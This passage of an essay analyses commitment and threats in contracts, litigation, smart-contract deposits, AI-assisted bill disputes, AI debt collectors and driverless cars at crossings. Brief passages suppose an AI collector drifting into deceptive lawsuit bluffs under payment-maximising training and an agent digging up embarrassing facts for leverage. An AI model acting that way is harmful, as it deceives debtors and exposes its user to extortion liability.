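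Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 2-718*, requires a stipulated sum to be reasonable given the expected or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of getting another adequate remedy. An unreasonably large sum is void. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* contains a similar rule. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted the *Restatement*'s explanation that contract remedies exist to compensate and not to punish.

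English courts apply a broader test, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a case it decided together with a dispute over a parking charge. In the joint leading judgment, Neuberger and Sumption (2015) held that a clause is a penalty if it burdens the party in breach out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the other side has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it can't be simply to punish.

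Talal El Makdessi had founded the largest advertising group in the Middle East. He and a partner sold a large stake in it for up to $147.5 million and promised not to compete with it, but El Makdessi stayed involved in a rival business. Under the contract, he lost up to $44,181,600 in later instalments, and the purchaser could buy his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill. The group's own claim against him for breach of his duties as a director settled for $500,000. The court upheld both clauses because much of what the purchaser had paid for depended on El Makdessi's loyalty. Neuberger and Sumption treated the lost instalments as an adjustment to the price.

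In the other case, ParkingEye, which ran a retail car park, charged Barry Beavis £85 for overstaying the two-hour limit by nearly an hour. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge by six votes to one. ParkingEye didn't have to show that his overstaying had cost it anything, because the landowners had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for shoppers and ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in the income that paid for the scheme.

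The stipulated sum of 100 in the delivery contract would probably fail in an American court if the buyer's loss of 30 is easy to work out. In England, the buyer would need an interest in delivery well beyond the 30 for the clause to stand. Neuberger and Sumption expected this to be rare for a simple damages clause, though they also started from a strong presumption in favour of terms negotiated by well-advised parties of similar bargaining strength. If the clause fails, the buyer can still claim ordinary damages of 30. This returns the parties to the middle row of the table, where the seller will accept the outsider's 70.

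Parties can sometimes avoid the rule against penalties by redrafting the contract. In English law, the rule applies only to sums owed for a breach, so a contract that lets the seller choose between delivering and paying 100 may escape it. Courts look at the substance of such terms, however, so an agent can't be sure that clever wording will work. Under several European civil codes and the Council of Europe's 1978 recommendations, a judge can reduce an excessive sum instead of cancelling it.

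### Clauses at a rival's expense

Posner's point that companies can look after themselves leaves out people who never signed the contract. In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a buyer and a seller can both gain, at a later competitor's expense, from a penalty the buyer would pay for switching suppliers.

Suppose the part is again worth 60 to the buyer and costs its current supplier 40 to make. A rival is about to enter the market. Its cost is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and only the rival will know which. Without a contract, the rival wins the sale by charging just under 40, the lowest price the current supplier could charge without losing money. The buyer gains 20, and the rival earns 20 on average.

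Before the rival arrives, the supplier offers the buyer a price of 35 with a fee of 25 for switching. The rival can then win the buyer only by charging 10 or less. A rival with a cost of 10 can barely afford to do this, and one with a cost of 30 can't. The buyer pays 35 in total either way. The supplier collects the fee half the time and loses 5 on the sale the other half, for an average gain of 10.

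| | Buyer | Current supplier | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Price of 35, switching fee of 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 |

The total falls by 5 because, half the time, the current supplier spends 40 making a part that the rival could have made for 30. In a doctoral thesis that includes a chapter written with Aghion, *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, Bolton (1986) concluded that such contracts are socially inefficient and keep out some competitors, but never all of them.

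American courts had met the problem long before. *It Takes Three to Tango* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) describes a 1922 case against United Shoe Machinery, which leased its machines on terms that made customers pay for switching to a rival. The court found that these leases had helped the company monopolise the market for more than fifty years. In 1976, before becoming a judge, Posner objected that customers wouldn't help strengthen a monopoly unless they were paid. In the example, they are paid with money that would otherwise have gone to the rival.

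The result depends on the supplier insisting on its fee. Suppose a rival with a cost of 30 offers the part for 39. Making the part would cost the supplier 40, so the supplier and buyer together save 1 if the supplier waives most of the fee and lets the buyer switch. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut its price to 10. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone removes Aghion and Bolton's effect. The effect returns if the supplier can also make investments specific to the relationship.

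Landeo and Spier tested this with Yale students, who played for money as the supplier, the buyer and the rival. Letting the supplier and buyer renegotiate made low stipulated sums and high prices from the rival more likely, as the theory predicts. Suppliers were also more generous than it predicts. When the buyer and the rival could talk before the buyer signed, the players divided the gains more equally and the rival was shut out less often.

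AI agents could make switching fees more harmful to rivals. An agent that can never waive the fee, or a program that collects it automatically, prevents the renegotiation that protects them. Rivals are outside the contract, so neither user would have any reason to complain about the harm.

Later papers reach different conclusions about how often companies would want such clauses. *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) replaces Aghion and Bolton's single possible rival with many, each of which must pay to enter the market. A breach penalty then discourages the entrants whose profits the contracting parties hoped to share, which makes the penalty less attractive to those parties. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) studies markets in which no single buyer is large enough to affect whether a rival enters. In its model, breakup fees profitably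 keep out even a much more efficient rival, and banning the fees benefits consumers. Users who each have an agent sign their subscriptions would also be too small individually to affect entry.

### A deposit held by a program

Software can collect a stipulated sum without a lawsuit if the seller pays it in beforehand. For the delivery contract, this would work as follows:

1. The two agents agree on the deposit, the delivery date, the evidence that will count as delivery, and where the money will go.
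2. The buyer's agent pays the price of 30 into a smart contract, and the seller's agent pays in a deposit of 30. Neither can withdraw the money alone.
3. On the delivery date, an outside source, such as the carrier's tracking system, sends the program a signed message reporting whether the part has arrived.
4. If it has, the program pays all 60 to the seller. If it hasn't, the program pays the 60 to the buyer, who recovers the price and receives 30 in compensation.

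The seller now expects to lose the full 30 if it breaks the contract, so the sum doesn't have to be larger to make up for the chance that the buyer never collects. But the seller has to tie up 30 until delivery, which may be difficult for a small business with many orders.

The third step is the weak one because the program can't verify by itself that a part has reached a warehouse. It relies on an outside source, which programmers call an oracle. If the buyer reports on delivery, it can deny receiving the part and keep both the part and the 60. The seller could also lie if it did the reporting. A neutral source can still be wrong. If the tracking system fails to register 2% of deliveries, an honest seller loses its deposit on one delivery in fifty. This costs it an average of 0.6 per delivery with a deposit of 30, or 2 with a deposit of 100, plus the payments it misses.

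A large deposit may still be worthwhile. Another chapter of Bolton's thesis concerns a principal who inspects an agent's work and punishes shirking. Bolton found that the best penalty is limited in size when inspections are sometimes wrong and the principal can't commit to an inspection policy in advance. If only one of these is true, the harshest penalty may still be best. A program can commit to an inspection policy, so errors alone don't prove that its deposits should be small, though somebody still has to pay for the mistakes.

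A neutral source may also take bribes. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that an intermediary who reports to such a program can sell false reports at little risk, because no single user can prove the cheating. Most systems in use rely on monitoring and punishing cheats, which is inadequate when one lie can earn far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which exploiting such an imbalance caused losses of $20 million. If a contract holds 60, a reporter should stand to lose more than 60 by lying.

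Automatic forfeiture works best when the evidence is digital. Ethereum requires people to deposit at least 32 ether before they can help confirm transactions. Anyone who signs two conflicting blocks of transactions loses part of that deposit. The two signatures prove the offence, so no outside witness is needed.

Developers have begun to adapt this idea to AI agents. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, lets agents publish an identity, collect feedback from customers and request independent checks of their work. In one kind of check, other parties stake money and rerun the job. The standard records the outcome but leaves the rules on deposits and forfeits to whoever runs the checks. Such a scheme works better for repeatable calculations than for deliveries, negotiations or legal advice.

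### When nobody can excuse the seller

Suppose a flood closes the port and the part arrives a week late. The program still pays the buyer on the deadline. A court might excuse the seller, depending on the contract and the circumstances. It might also strike down an excessive deposit, or find that the buyer had tricked the seller into agreeing to it.

Money handled by a program is still subject to the law. The English rule on penalties also covers forfeited deposits. Neuberger and Sumption cite a sale of land in Jamaica in which the seller could not keep a deposit of 25%, because the customary figure there was 10%. *Section 2-718* similarly lets a buyer who breaks a contract recover any payments beyond what the seller is entitled to keep. But the party that lost the deposit has to go to court to get it back, and may not know who received it. A deposit of 100 that is forfeited automatically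 could therefore work as a penalty in practice, even where a court would not have enforced one.

Chan and colleagues propose two kinds of infrastructure that could help. One links an agent to a person or company who can answer for what it does, so that the seller knows whom to sue. The other, which they call a rollback, would void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback restores some of a court's power to excuse a forfeit, but a seller whose forfeits are easily reversed has not really committed itself. One compromise is to hold the money for a few days after the program decides, so that an independent arbitrator can correct an obvious mistake.

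The contract should also let the two sides agree to release the deposit. This would barely weaken the seller's promise, because the buyer receives the deposit and so will agree to a release only in return for at least 30. The seller can afford that if the outsider offers 70. In the supplier example at the start, by contrast, the customer would have dropped its threat without being paid, because cancelling its orders hurt it too.

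### Language models with enforceable contracts

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would use contracts enforced by code. Its main results come from GPT-4 agents playing three games in which selfish moves help the player who makes them but hurt the group. Before a round, a randomly chosen agent could propose a fine for selfish moves, to be shared among the other players. If the others accepted, the code collected the fine after the round.

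The simplest game was a prisoner's dilemma between two agents. In one example, an agent that betrayed its partner earned 30, but a fine of 15 reduced this to 15, less than the 20 it would have earned by cooperating. The agents learned to cooperate after about one round, and their combined rewards tripled. In the second game, agents decided how much to invest in a common fund, and contracts raised total rewards by 40%. In 80% of the runs, every agent invested the full amount. In one of the remaining runs, an agent refused to invest or sign a contract, and the other agents began to copy it.

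In the third, more complicated game, agents moved around a grid picking apples, which grew back faster near other apples. A fine for picking in sparse areas raised total rewards by 33% and made the apples last 18 rounds instead of 13. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. Yan and colleagues concluded that simple contracts suited the models of the time better. Each version of the apple game had only five runs. Several generations of stronger models have also replaced GPT-4 since then, and they may be able to handle more complex contracts.

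In another version, only half of the agents could sign contracts. They did 28.6% better than the others, though their lead shrank as the game went on. The contracts also affected the agents without them, who began picking apples more aggressively even when they knew how the contracts worked.

Sun and colleagues raise another concern about fairness. In earlier research on agents that learned by trial and error, one agent could learn to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gain from cooperating and left the others only slightly better off than if they had refused. An agent that signs any contract that is better than no deal could be exploited in this way.

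These experiments show that language models can understand a fine and respond to it. They leave out the hard parts of the delivery contract, because the code tracked every move and always correctly identified who had broken the agreement.

### Drafting a threat or making one

Suppose the buyer's agent proposes a deposit of 30 and threatens that the buyer will take it if the part doesn't arrive. This threat is self-enforcing, at least when collecting costs little, because the buyer will still want the money after a breach. The clause binds the seller rather than the buyer, and the seller may regret signing it once the outsider offers 50.

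The agents on both sides are therefore mainly drafting terms that a court or a program will enforce. Both need authority to sign, but neither has to be built so that it can't reverse a decision. An agent with a blanket incapacity could still propose or accept the clause. A stricter design that also stopped an agent from exposing its principal to a future loss would rule out almost every contract, since even a purchase order obliges the buyer to pay later.

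But some deposits do need a binding threat. A sample contract in the documentation for Solidity, a programming language for smart contracts, avoids the need for an outside witness by taking money from both sides. Under its terms, the buyer and the seller in the delivery contract would each deposit 60, twice the price. The money stays locked until the buyer confirms that the part has arrived. The buyer then gets back 30, and the seller gets 90, its own 60 plus the price.

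Suppose the seller never sends the part. The buyer loses its whole 60 if it refuses to confirm delivery, but gets 30 back if it confirms falsely. A buyer who cares only about money will confirm, and a seller who foresees this can keep the part and still collect the price. The arrangement protects the buyer only if the seller believes the buyer would rather leave the money locked. People may be angry enough to do that, but an agent looking after its user's money would not, unless it had a fixed instruction never to confirm a delivery that hadn't arrived.

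The same arrangement gives a dishonest buyer power over an honest seller. After receiving the part, the buyer could refuse to confirm delivery unless the seller pays it 20. The seller has 90 at stake and the buyer only 30, so the seller may well pay. If the carrier loses the part through nobody's fault, a buyer's agent that sticks to its instruction leaves all 120 locked up for good. With a deposit that goes to the buyer, the agent doesn't need such an instruction, but the two sides need someone they both trust to report whether the part arrived.

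## Threatening to sue or dispute a bill

In June 2025 a 62-year-old man in California died of a heart attack after running a 5K. He had let his health insurance lapse, and six weeks after his death the hospital billed his family $195,628 for four hours of trying to save him. Business Insider's *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill* is a relative's account of getting the bill down to about $33,000. Moneywise's *New York man lost brother-in-law to a heart attack* names the relative as Matt Rosenberg and gives the final figure as $37,000.

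Rosenberg asked for an itemised bill and got a list of codes that only the hospital's accounting system used. After a long wait, he received the standard procedure codes and had Claude compare each one with Medicare's billing rules. He checked the results with ChatGPT and his own research. Claude then helped him write a letter threatening a lawsuit, bad publicity and appearances before legislative committees, according to *I'm getting (cautiously) AI-curious* (Weissmann, 2025).

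The hospital had apparently charged for a main procedure and again for its parts. Kanchwala (2025), in *How This Family Reduces Hospital Bill By Over 83% Using AI Chatbot*, puts these duplicates at around $100,000, which would be roughly three fifths of the reduction. It's hard to be sure that exposing them saved that much, because Rosenberg also argued that nobody should pay more than Medicare would, and a bill at Medicare's prices would have removed both the duplicates and the ordinary markup. The hospital could also have disputed that Medicare's rules applied to an uninsured man of 62, since they govern claims to Medicare. Weissmann, who reports on American medical costs, said he had not verified the story.

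*Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a smaller case in which the hospital did comment. A collection agency told Jackie Davalos that she owed $22,604 for an emergency room visit two years earlier. The hospital had wrongly recorded her as uninsured. The hospital's parent company removed one medication charge but insisted she pay the rest, so her partner, Walter Kerr, gave the records to Claude. He used many of its arguments in a letter to the executives, and the hospital soon waived the whole bill. A spokesperson acknowledged a clerical error.

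A legal aid lawyer who reviewed a summary of that dispute thought Claude got some of the law wrong. Some of the requirements Claude suggested the hospital had broken apply only to insurers or outside debt collectors. So the letter may have worked because it frightened the executives, or because it reached somebody who could correct the record.

### When suing is worth the cost

A threat to sue is self-enforcing if the claimant would expect to gain by suing after the other side refuses to pay. Suppose a company owes a customer $800 and the customer has a 90% chance of proving it in court. The claim is then worth $720 on average. If suing costs $1,000 in fees and lost time, the customer would lose $280 by going ahead, and a company that knows this can ignore the letter. If suing costs $100, the customer expects to gain $620 and the threat is real. (This assumes that each side pays its own costs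 whoever wins, which is the usual American rule.)

If the company would also spend $300 defending the case, a lawsuit would cost it $1,020 on average. Any settlement between $620 and $1,020 therefore leaves both sides better off than a trial.

Small claims courts already make suing cheaper because their procedures are simple enough to follow without a lawyer. In An Arm and Leg's *David v Goliath* (2020), a podcast episode that predates the current chatbots, Jeffrey Fox explains how he used small claims court to beat a large hospital over a bill. AI reduces the work of reading the bill, finding the rules and drafting the claim, but people still have to pay the filing fee and go to court. Kerr, who went on to help other people dispute their bills, found that some gave up even with help.

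Weak claims also get cheaper to pursue. The next table compares the $800 claim above with another $800 claim that has only a 5% chance of success.

| Cost of suing | Average gain with a 90% chance | Average gain with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$280 | −$960 |
| $100 | +$620 | −$60 |
| $20 | +$700 | +$20 |

A cost of $100 separates the two claims well, because only the customer with the strong claim will sue. At $1,000 neither sues, and at $20 both do. Bebchuk and Chang (1996) describe both problems in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*. When people can't be certain how a case will end, high costs can keep sound claims out of court, while low costs can bring in frivolous ones. A filing fee may therefore be worth keeping once AI has made everything else nearly free, even if the fee looks like a mere obstacle.

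### How a losing lawsuit can bring a settlement

Even the customer who would lose $280 by suing may be able to get paid. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, explained this by pointing out that the costs of a lawsuit fall due over time. Suppose the customer's $1,000 comes in two halves, one for preparing the case and one for the trial, and the company faces the same costs. The reasoning runs backwards from the trial:

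1. By the time of the trial, the customer has already spent the first $500. Going on costs another $500 and brings in $720 on average, so the customer will go on.
2. From that point, a trial is worth $220 to the customer and costs the company $1,220. If they settle halfway between those figures, the company pays $720.
3. At the outset, the customer can foresee this. Spending $500 to reach a settlement of $720 is worthwhile, so the threat to start is credible. The company would spend $500 and then pay $720, and it does better to settle at once.

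Splitting the difference again gives $720. The customer gets the full average value of the claim without spending anything, even though fighting the case to the end would have been a mistake.

The result depends partly on the company's costs. If the company could defend itself for nothing, the same method gives a settlement of $470 just before the trial, which is too little to make it worthwhile for the claimant to spend the first $500. With three equal stages instead of two, the threat works again and the company pays $220 at the start. *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk 1996) finds more generally that dividing the costs more finely may help the claimant and can never hurt.

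A company can defeat this strategy by committing itself never to settle. The customer then faces the full $1,000 cost and doesn't start a lawsuit. This is a binding threat, because if a customer did start one, the company would rather pay $720 than fight on at an average cost of $1,220. The company could try to make the threat credible by giving its claims agent no power to settle. But customers who can sue for $100 will sue anyway, and the company will pay an average of $1,020 for each claim it could have settled for less.

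A claimant with a poor case can extract money in other ways. In David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell's 1985 model, the claimant can file cheaply, and the defendant has to pay for a response or lose by default. If responding costs $300, a defendant may pay nearly that much to settle even a worthless claim. The economist Eric Rasmusen gives an example of a defendant that economised on its defence and lost. A policeman shot his wife, who then sued New York City for failing to test its officers for mental disorders. She won after calling fifteen witnesses, while the city called none.

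### Making sure the claimant will sue

A customer whose threat isn't credible can arrange for someone else to bear the cost of suing. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client wins and nothing if the client loses. If the share is a third and the lawyer also covers the costs, the customer with the $800 claim expects $480 from suing and has no reason to back down. But the lawyer would expect only $240 for $1,000 of work and would refuse the case. With the same costs and odds, the lawyer would expect $2,400 from an $8,000 claim. A signed agreement on a claim of that size is therefore also some evidence to the other side that a lawyer has looked at the case and thinks it can win.

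Legal insurance makes a threat to sue credible for smaller claims. Once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer bears the $1,000 cost of suing, so suing is worth the full $720 to the customer. Insurers commonly fund only cases with reasonable prospects, so the threat becomes convincing when the insurer has approved the claim. Paying a lawyer in advance has a similar effect. Rasmusen notes that if a client authorises the spending before anyone has assessed the case, whoever then runs it has little incentive to drop it, even if it is weak.

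These arrangements work as commitment devices because the customer doesn't have to pay for the lawsuit when deciding whether to sue. The customer then actually wants to sue if the company refuses, so even an agent with a blanket incapacity can make the threat. A flat monthly fee for an AI service that prepares claims would work similarly, since the user pays nothing extra for each additional claim.

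### Letters that cost almost nothing

Sending a letter is much cheaper than suing, and people who would never sue can send one. Suppose a company receives many letters that each offer to settle an $800 claim for $700. If refused, some senders will sue, at a cost of $100, and the rest will give up. Refusing a sender who will sue costs the company $1,020 on average, and refusing the others costs nothing. Paying everyone is cheaper than refusing everyone only if more than about 69% of the senders will sue.

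If AI adds enough empty demands to push the share below that, the company is better off refusing them all. Customers with sound claims then have to go to court, where they net $620 instead of $700, and the company also spends more on their claims. It could investigate each letter instead, but that costs money too.

A detailed letter with the right codes and statutes used to be modest evidence that the sender was serious, because writing it took hours of work or a lawyer. It is much weaker evidence now. A customer who means to sue can make up for this by attaching a completed court form or by paying the filing fee before negotiating.

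With AI, insurance appeals also take less effort to write than to read. POZ's *AI vs. AI* describes a free service from the nonprofit Counterforce Health that analyses a denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal. The founder of Claimable, a company that sells help with appeals, told an interviewer that an appropriately qualified person has to read each one. As Weissmann points out, he has a product to sell, but if he's right, every appeal raises the insurer's costs. The American Hospital Association has alerted its members that patients are using AI to dispute bills. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Uncover Hidden Medical Bill Discounts for Patients* (2026) reports experts' warnings that such disputes may raise the cost of healthcare and that the tools can misclassify charges.

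Making the loser pay both sides' costs would discourage the weakest claims. The customer with a 5% chance who can sue at a cost of $20 would then expect to lose $264 if the company spends $300 on its defence. But the rule would also deter people with reasonable cases. A customer with an even chance of winning $800, who spends only $100, would expect to lose $150 against a company that spends $1,000. Bebchuk and Chang concluded that neither this rule nor the American one leads to the best decisions about when to sue. They also analysed rules that depend on how clearly one side won, which could penalise the customer with a 5% chance but not the one with an even chance.

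In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that sells AI legal help and had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer". The agency had alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence. Because the order concerns advertising, it does not settle who is responsible when a customer uses a chatbot to send a baseless legal threat.

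### Threats that undo a settlement

American contract law can let a party cancel a settlement that it accepted because of an improper threat, if it had no reasonable alternative. Under section 176 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, improper threats include threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), threats of criminal prosecution, and threats to sue in bad faith. A customer who threatens to sue over an invented debt is acting in bad faith, but one who honestly believes that the company owes $800 isn't doing so just because the claim might fail.

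Section 176 also covers some threats that would otherwise be lawful, but only where the resulting deal is unfair. One kind is a threat to do something that would harm the other side without significantly benefiting the person making the threat, which is close to a description of a binding threat. The customer who would lose $280 by suing may be making such a threat, but a settlement of $800 for an $800 debt is fair and should stand. If the customer used the threat to get $5,000, the company would have a much better argument for cancelling the deal. Proportion therefore matters under the law, as it does under the working test, but the terms of the deal matter as well as the size of the threat.

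Lawyers have to follow further rules. An older American Bar Association code prohibited them from threatening criminal charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil case. The association left that rule out of its 1983 model rules and later advised that such a threat can be proper if the charge is well founded and related to the civil claim. But states set their own rules, and California still forbids lawyers to threaten criminal, administrative or disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. A chatbot trained on lawyers' letters from across the country could easily suggest a threat that a California lawyer may not make.

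People who write their own letters don't have to follow those professional rules, but they can still commit extortion. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer had committed extortion by demanding a seven-figure payment from the dancer Michael Flatley and threatening to publicise a rape accusation and report other alleged offences to the authorities. Rosenberg's threat was very different because the bad publicity concerned the bill he was disputing. But an agent told to find whatever pressure works might search the web for embarrassing facts about a hospital executive and put them in the letter, which could get its user into serious trouble.

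### What an AI debt collector intends

Debt collectors face a stricter rule about sincerity. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law from 1977, prohibits them from threatening any action they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. It applies mainly to companies that collect consumer debts for others, so it would normally cover the agency that contacted Davalos but not a hospital collecting its own bills in its own name. Her partner would not break this law by threatening a lawsuit he had no plan to file.

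The ban on threatening what one cannot legally do is relatively easy to apply to software. Federal rules prohibit collectors from suing, or threatening to sue, over a debt that is too old to enforce in court. An AI collector can check the date of the last payment before it sends anything, but if the recorded date is wrong, it can break this rule without anyone wanting to deceive the debtor.

Intention is harder to establish, because a language model can write "we intend to sue" when nobody at the company has considered suing. It makes sense to look for intention in the company's own decisions and practice, as courts did long before AI. In 1996, a federal appeals court upheld penalties in *United States v. National Financial Services* over threats to sue people for small magazine bills when nobody intended to sue. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a lawyer had let a collection agency put his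 printed signature on about a million letters a year. Another appeals court found the letters misleading because they falsely implied that he had considered the individual debtor's case. A collector that has a model write letters under a lawyer's name is open to the same objection, even if the model tailors each letter to the debtor.

Suppose a collector has thousands of $150 debts and a 70% chance of recovering the money when it sues over one. Each suit is then worth $105 on average, before costs. If suing costs $200, the collector won't do it, and a letter that threatens to sue is an unlawful bluff. If AI reduces the cost to $60, the collector gains an average of $45 from each suit and can truthfully say that it will sue. The lower costs that help the customer with the $800 claim would therefore also help collectors, and would make previously illegal threats lawful. This could be hard on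 debtors, who often don't respond to a lawsuit and lose by default even when the amount is wrong.

A collector that sues on only one account in fifty can't safely send all fifty people a letter saying it will sue. Changing "will" to "may" might not be enough, since courts consider how an unsophisticated reader would understand the letter. The collector can avoid the problem by first choosing which accounts it will sue on and then mentioning a lawsuit only to those people.

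A model may also start bluffing without being told to. If the company trains or adjusts it to increase payments, and letters that mention court bring in more money, the model will tend to mention court more often. Under the Act, a collector can normally be liable even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. It can escape liability for a genuine error if it had procedures reasonably designed to prevent that error, but it would have trouble showing this if it had never checked what the model was writing. In a joint statement in April 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and two other federal bodies said that existing laws apply to automated systems as they do to other practices.

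The company can take the decision to threaten a lawsuit away from the model. Each account could have a field that records whether someone with authority has approved suing, and by what date, and a short program could block any letter that mentions suing when the field is empty. The company should also compare its letters with the cases it files. If it approved 1,000 suits and filed 12, the approvals are poor evidence that it intended to sue.

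A collector could even have a program file the suit automatically when the deadline passes. That would make the threat very credible, but the collector might end up suing someone who paid the day before or has a good reason not to pay. In most courts above the small claims level, a company also needs a lawyer to file for it, and the lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing. The program can prepare the papers, but the lawyer must be free not to file them.

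## Driverless cars that always give way

Driverless cars that stop for anyone in their way are the nearest thing so far to a real trial of agents that cannot threaten. A debt collector that never sues may still get paid by people who don't know this, but these cars have no such protection, because everyone on the street can watch them stop. The restriction goes further than a blanket incapacity, since a car that always brakes can't carry out a threat to keep going even if its passenger wants it to.

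### The game of chicken

Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. Stopping costs either of them 5 seconds, and a collision would be as bad for each as losing 1,000,000 seconds, or nearly twelve days. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The losses in seconds are:

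| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 5, car 5 | Pedestrian 5, car 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car 5 | Pedestrian 1,000,000, car 1,000,000 |

A pedestrian will cross if certain that the car will stop, since waiting would only lose 5 seconds, and will wait if certain that the car will keep going. The same reasoning applies to the car, so whichever side can convince the other that it won't stop goes first. If both make themselves unable to stop, they collide.

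The threat works even if the car will almost certainly stop. If the car keeps going with probability q, a pedestrian who crosses loses 1,000,000q seconds on average, which is more than 5 seconds when q is above one in 200,000.

### Pedestrians with nothing to fear

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used this game to predict that people would take advantage of cautious cars. In a shorter account, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he observed that pedestrians on most streets give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or inattentive. Human drivers therefore pose a credible threat without intending to. A driverless car removes that doubt, so people can cross wherever they like as long as it has room to brake. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the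 passenger's experience to driving along a road full of unsupervised small children.

How long the passenger waits depends heavily on how busy the street is. Suppose people arrive at random, each one steps out ahead of the car, and the car needs a clear gap of 5 seconds to get through. Its average wait in seconds is (e^(rT) − 1)/r − T, where r is the average number of arrivals per second and T is the length of the gap, here 5 seconds.

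| People arriving per minute | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| 30 | 17 seconds |
| 60 | 142 seconds |

If half of the 60 people waited for the car, the delay would fall from 142 seconds to 17. So a threat that worked on only some of them would still save the car a lot of time.

Pedestrians must also know that the car is driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that they may not be able to tell while both kinds of car share the road. Suppose one car in ten has a human driver, and human drivers fail to stop one time in 10,000. A pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart then faces a one in 100,000 chance that the car won't stop, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reached a similar conclusion with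 a separate model, in which pedestrians hesitate if they think a human is driving and cross more boldly if they think a computer is.

*Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* (Camara and Fox, 2020) describes trials of a driverless minibus in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Within days, people had learned that it stopped for any obstacle, and some began stepping in front of it on purpose. They did this mostly for fun, a motive that the payoffs above leave out. It delays passengers just as much as when someone steps out because they are in a hurry.

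### A small chance of not stopping

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the approach to the crossing as well as the final moment. Their model works as follows:

1. The road and the pedestrian's path consist of squares, and time passes in turns. On each turn, both sides choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. They can't steer, signal or stop completely.
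2. Every turn spent travelling has a small cost, and a collision has a large one.
3. If one side slows while the other doesn't, the faster one gets ahead and goes first. If both make the same choice, they are still level and must choose again.
4. The best strategy comes from working backwards from the crossing, since the value of each position depends on the positions that can follow it.

When the two sides start level, each has a small chance of slowing at first, which rises towards one half as they get closer. Once each is as likely to slow as not, they stay level on half of the turns, so the chance of still being level after ten such turns is about 1 in 1,000. Starting further away makes a collision less likely but never rules it out. Fox and colleagues concluded that if position is the only way to signal intent, the best strategies on both sides include some chance of allowing a collision.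 A car that always yields makes no progress through a steady stream of pedestrians, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Taken literally, this means programming a car to hit somebody occasionally. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call that unethical and point out that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They suggest replacing the rare collision with a much milder penalty, which has to happen much more often because it is so much smaller. A car could sound its horn or come uncomfortably close, and they mention that some people have proposed jets of water. If an unpleasant encounter feels as bad as losing 10 seconds, it must happen more than half the time to deter somebody who would save 5 seconds by crossing.

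When a car comes close, it is unpleasant partly because the pedestrian has to trust the car. Camara and Fox give formulas for the distances at which the pedestrian depends on it. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is moving at 5 metres per second on a dry road and reacts in half a second, and a pedestrian reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 metres per second. If the car is more than about 11 metres away, the pedestrian can get across even if the car doesn't slow down. Within about 4 metres, the car can't stop in time. Between those distances, only the car can prevent a collision. A car could make people uneasy by coming within that range, but a sensor fault or a slippery road could then cause an injury.

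*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the model's first test with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small driverless car, which used the model to choose between full and half speed every half second. For safety, the car's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take small steps, and a passenger could cut the power. The researchers recorded 572 moments when the car and the pedestrian were on course to conflict, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of them. But the researchers kept moving the car's starting point to make the contest close, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a car would go first on a street.

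The closer the volunteers got to the car, the more likely they were to have slowed down, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that they considered a collision only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers were avoiding the discomfort of a close approach, or that they trusted the passenger to prevent an accident. Three volunteers forced an emergency stop. They later said they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They knew somebody could overrule the car, just as the seller in the earlier example can appeal to the buyer to overrule the agent. In earlier virtual-reality experiments, where the simulated car could hit them, people gave far more weight to avoiding a collision than to saving time.

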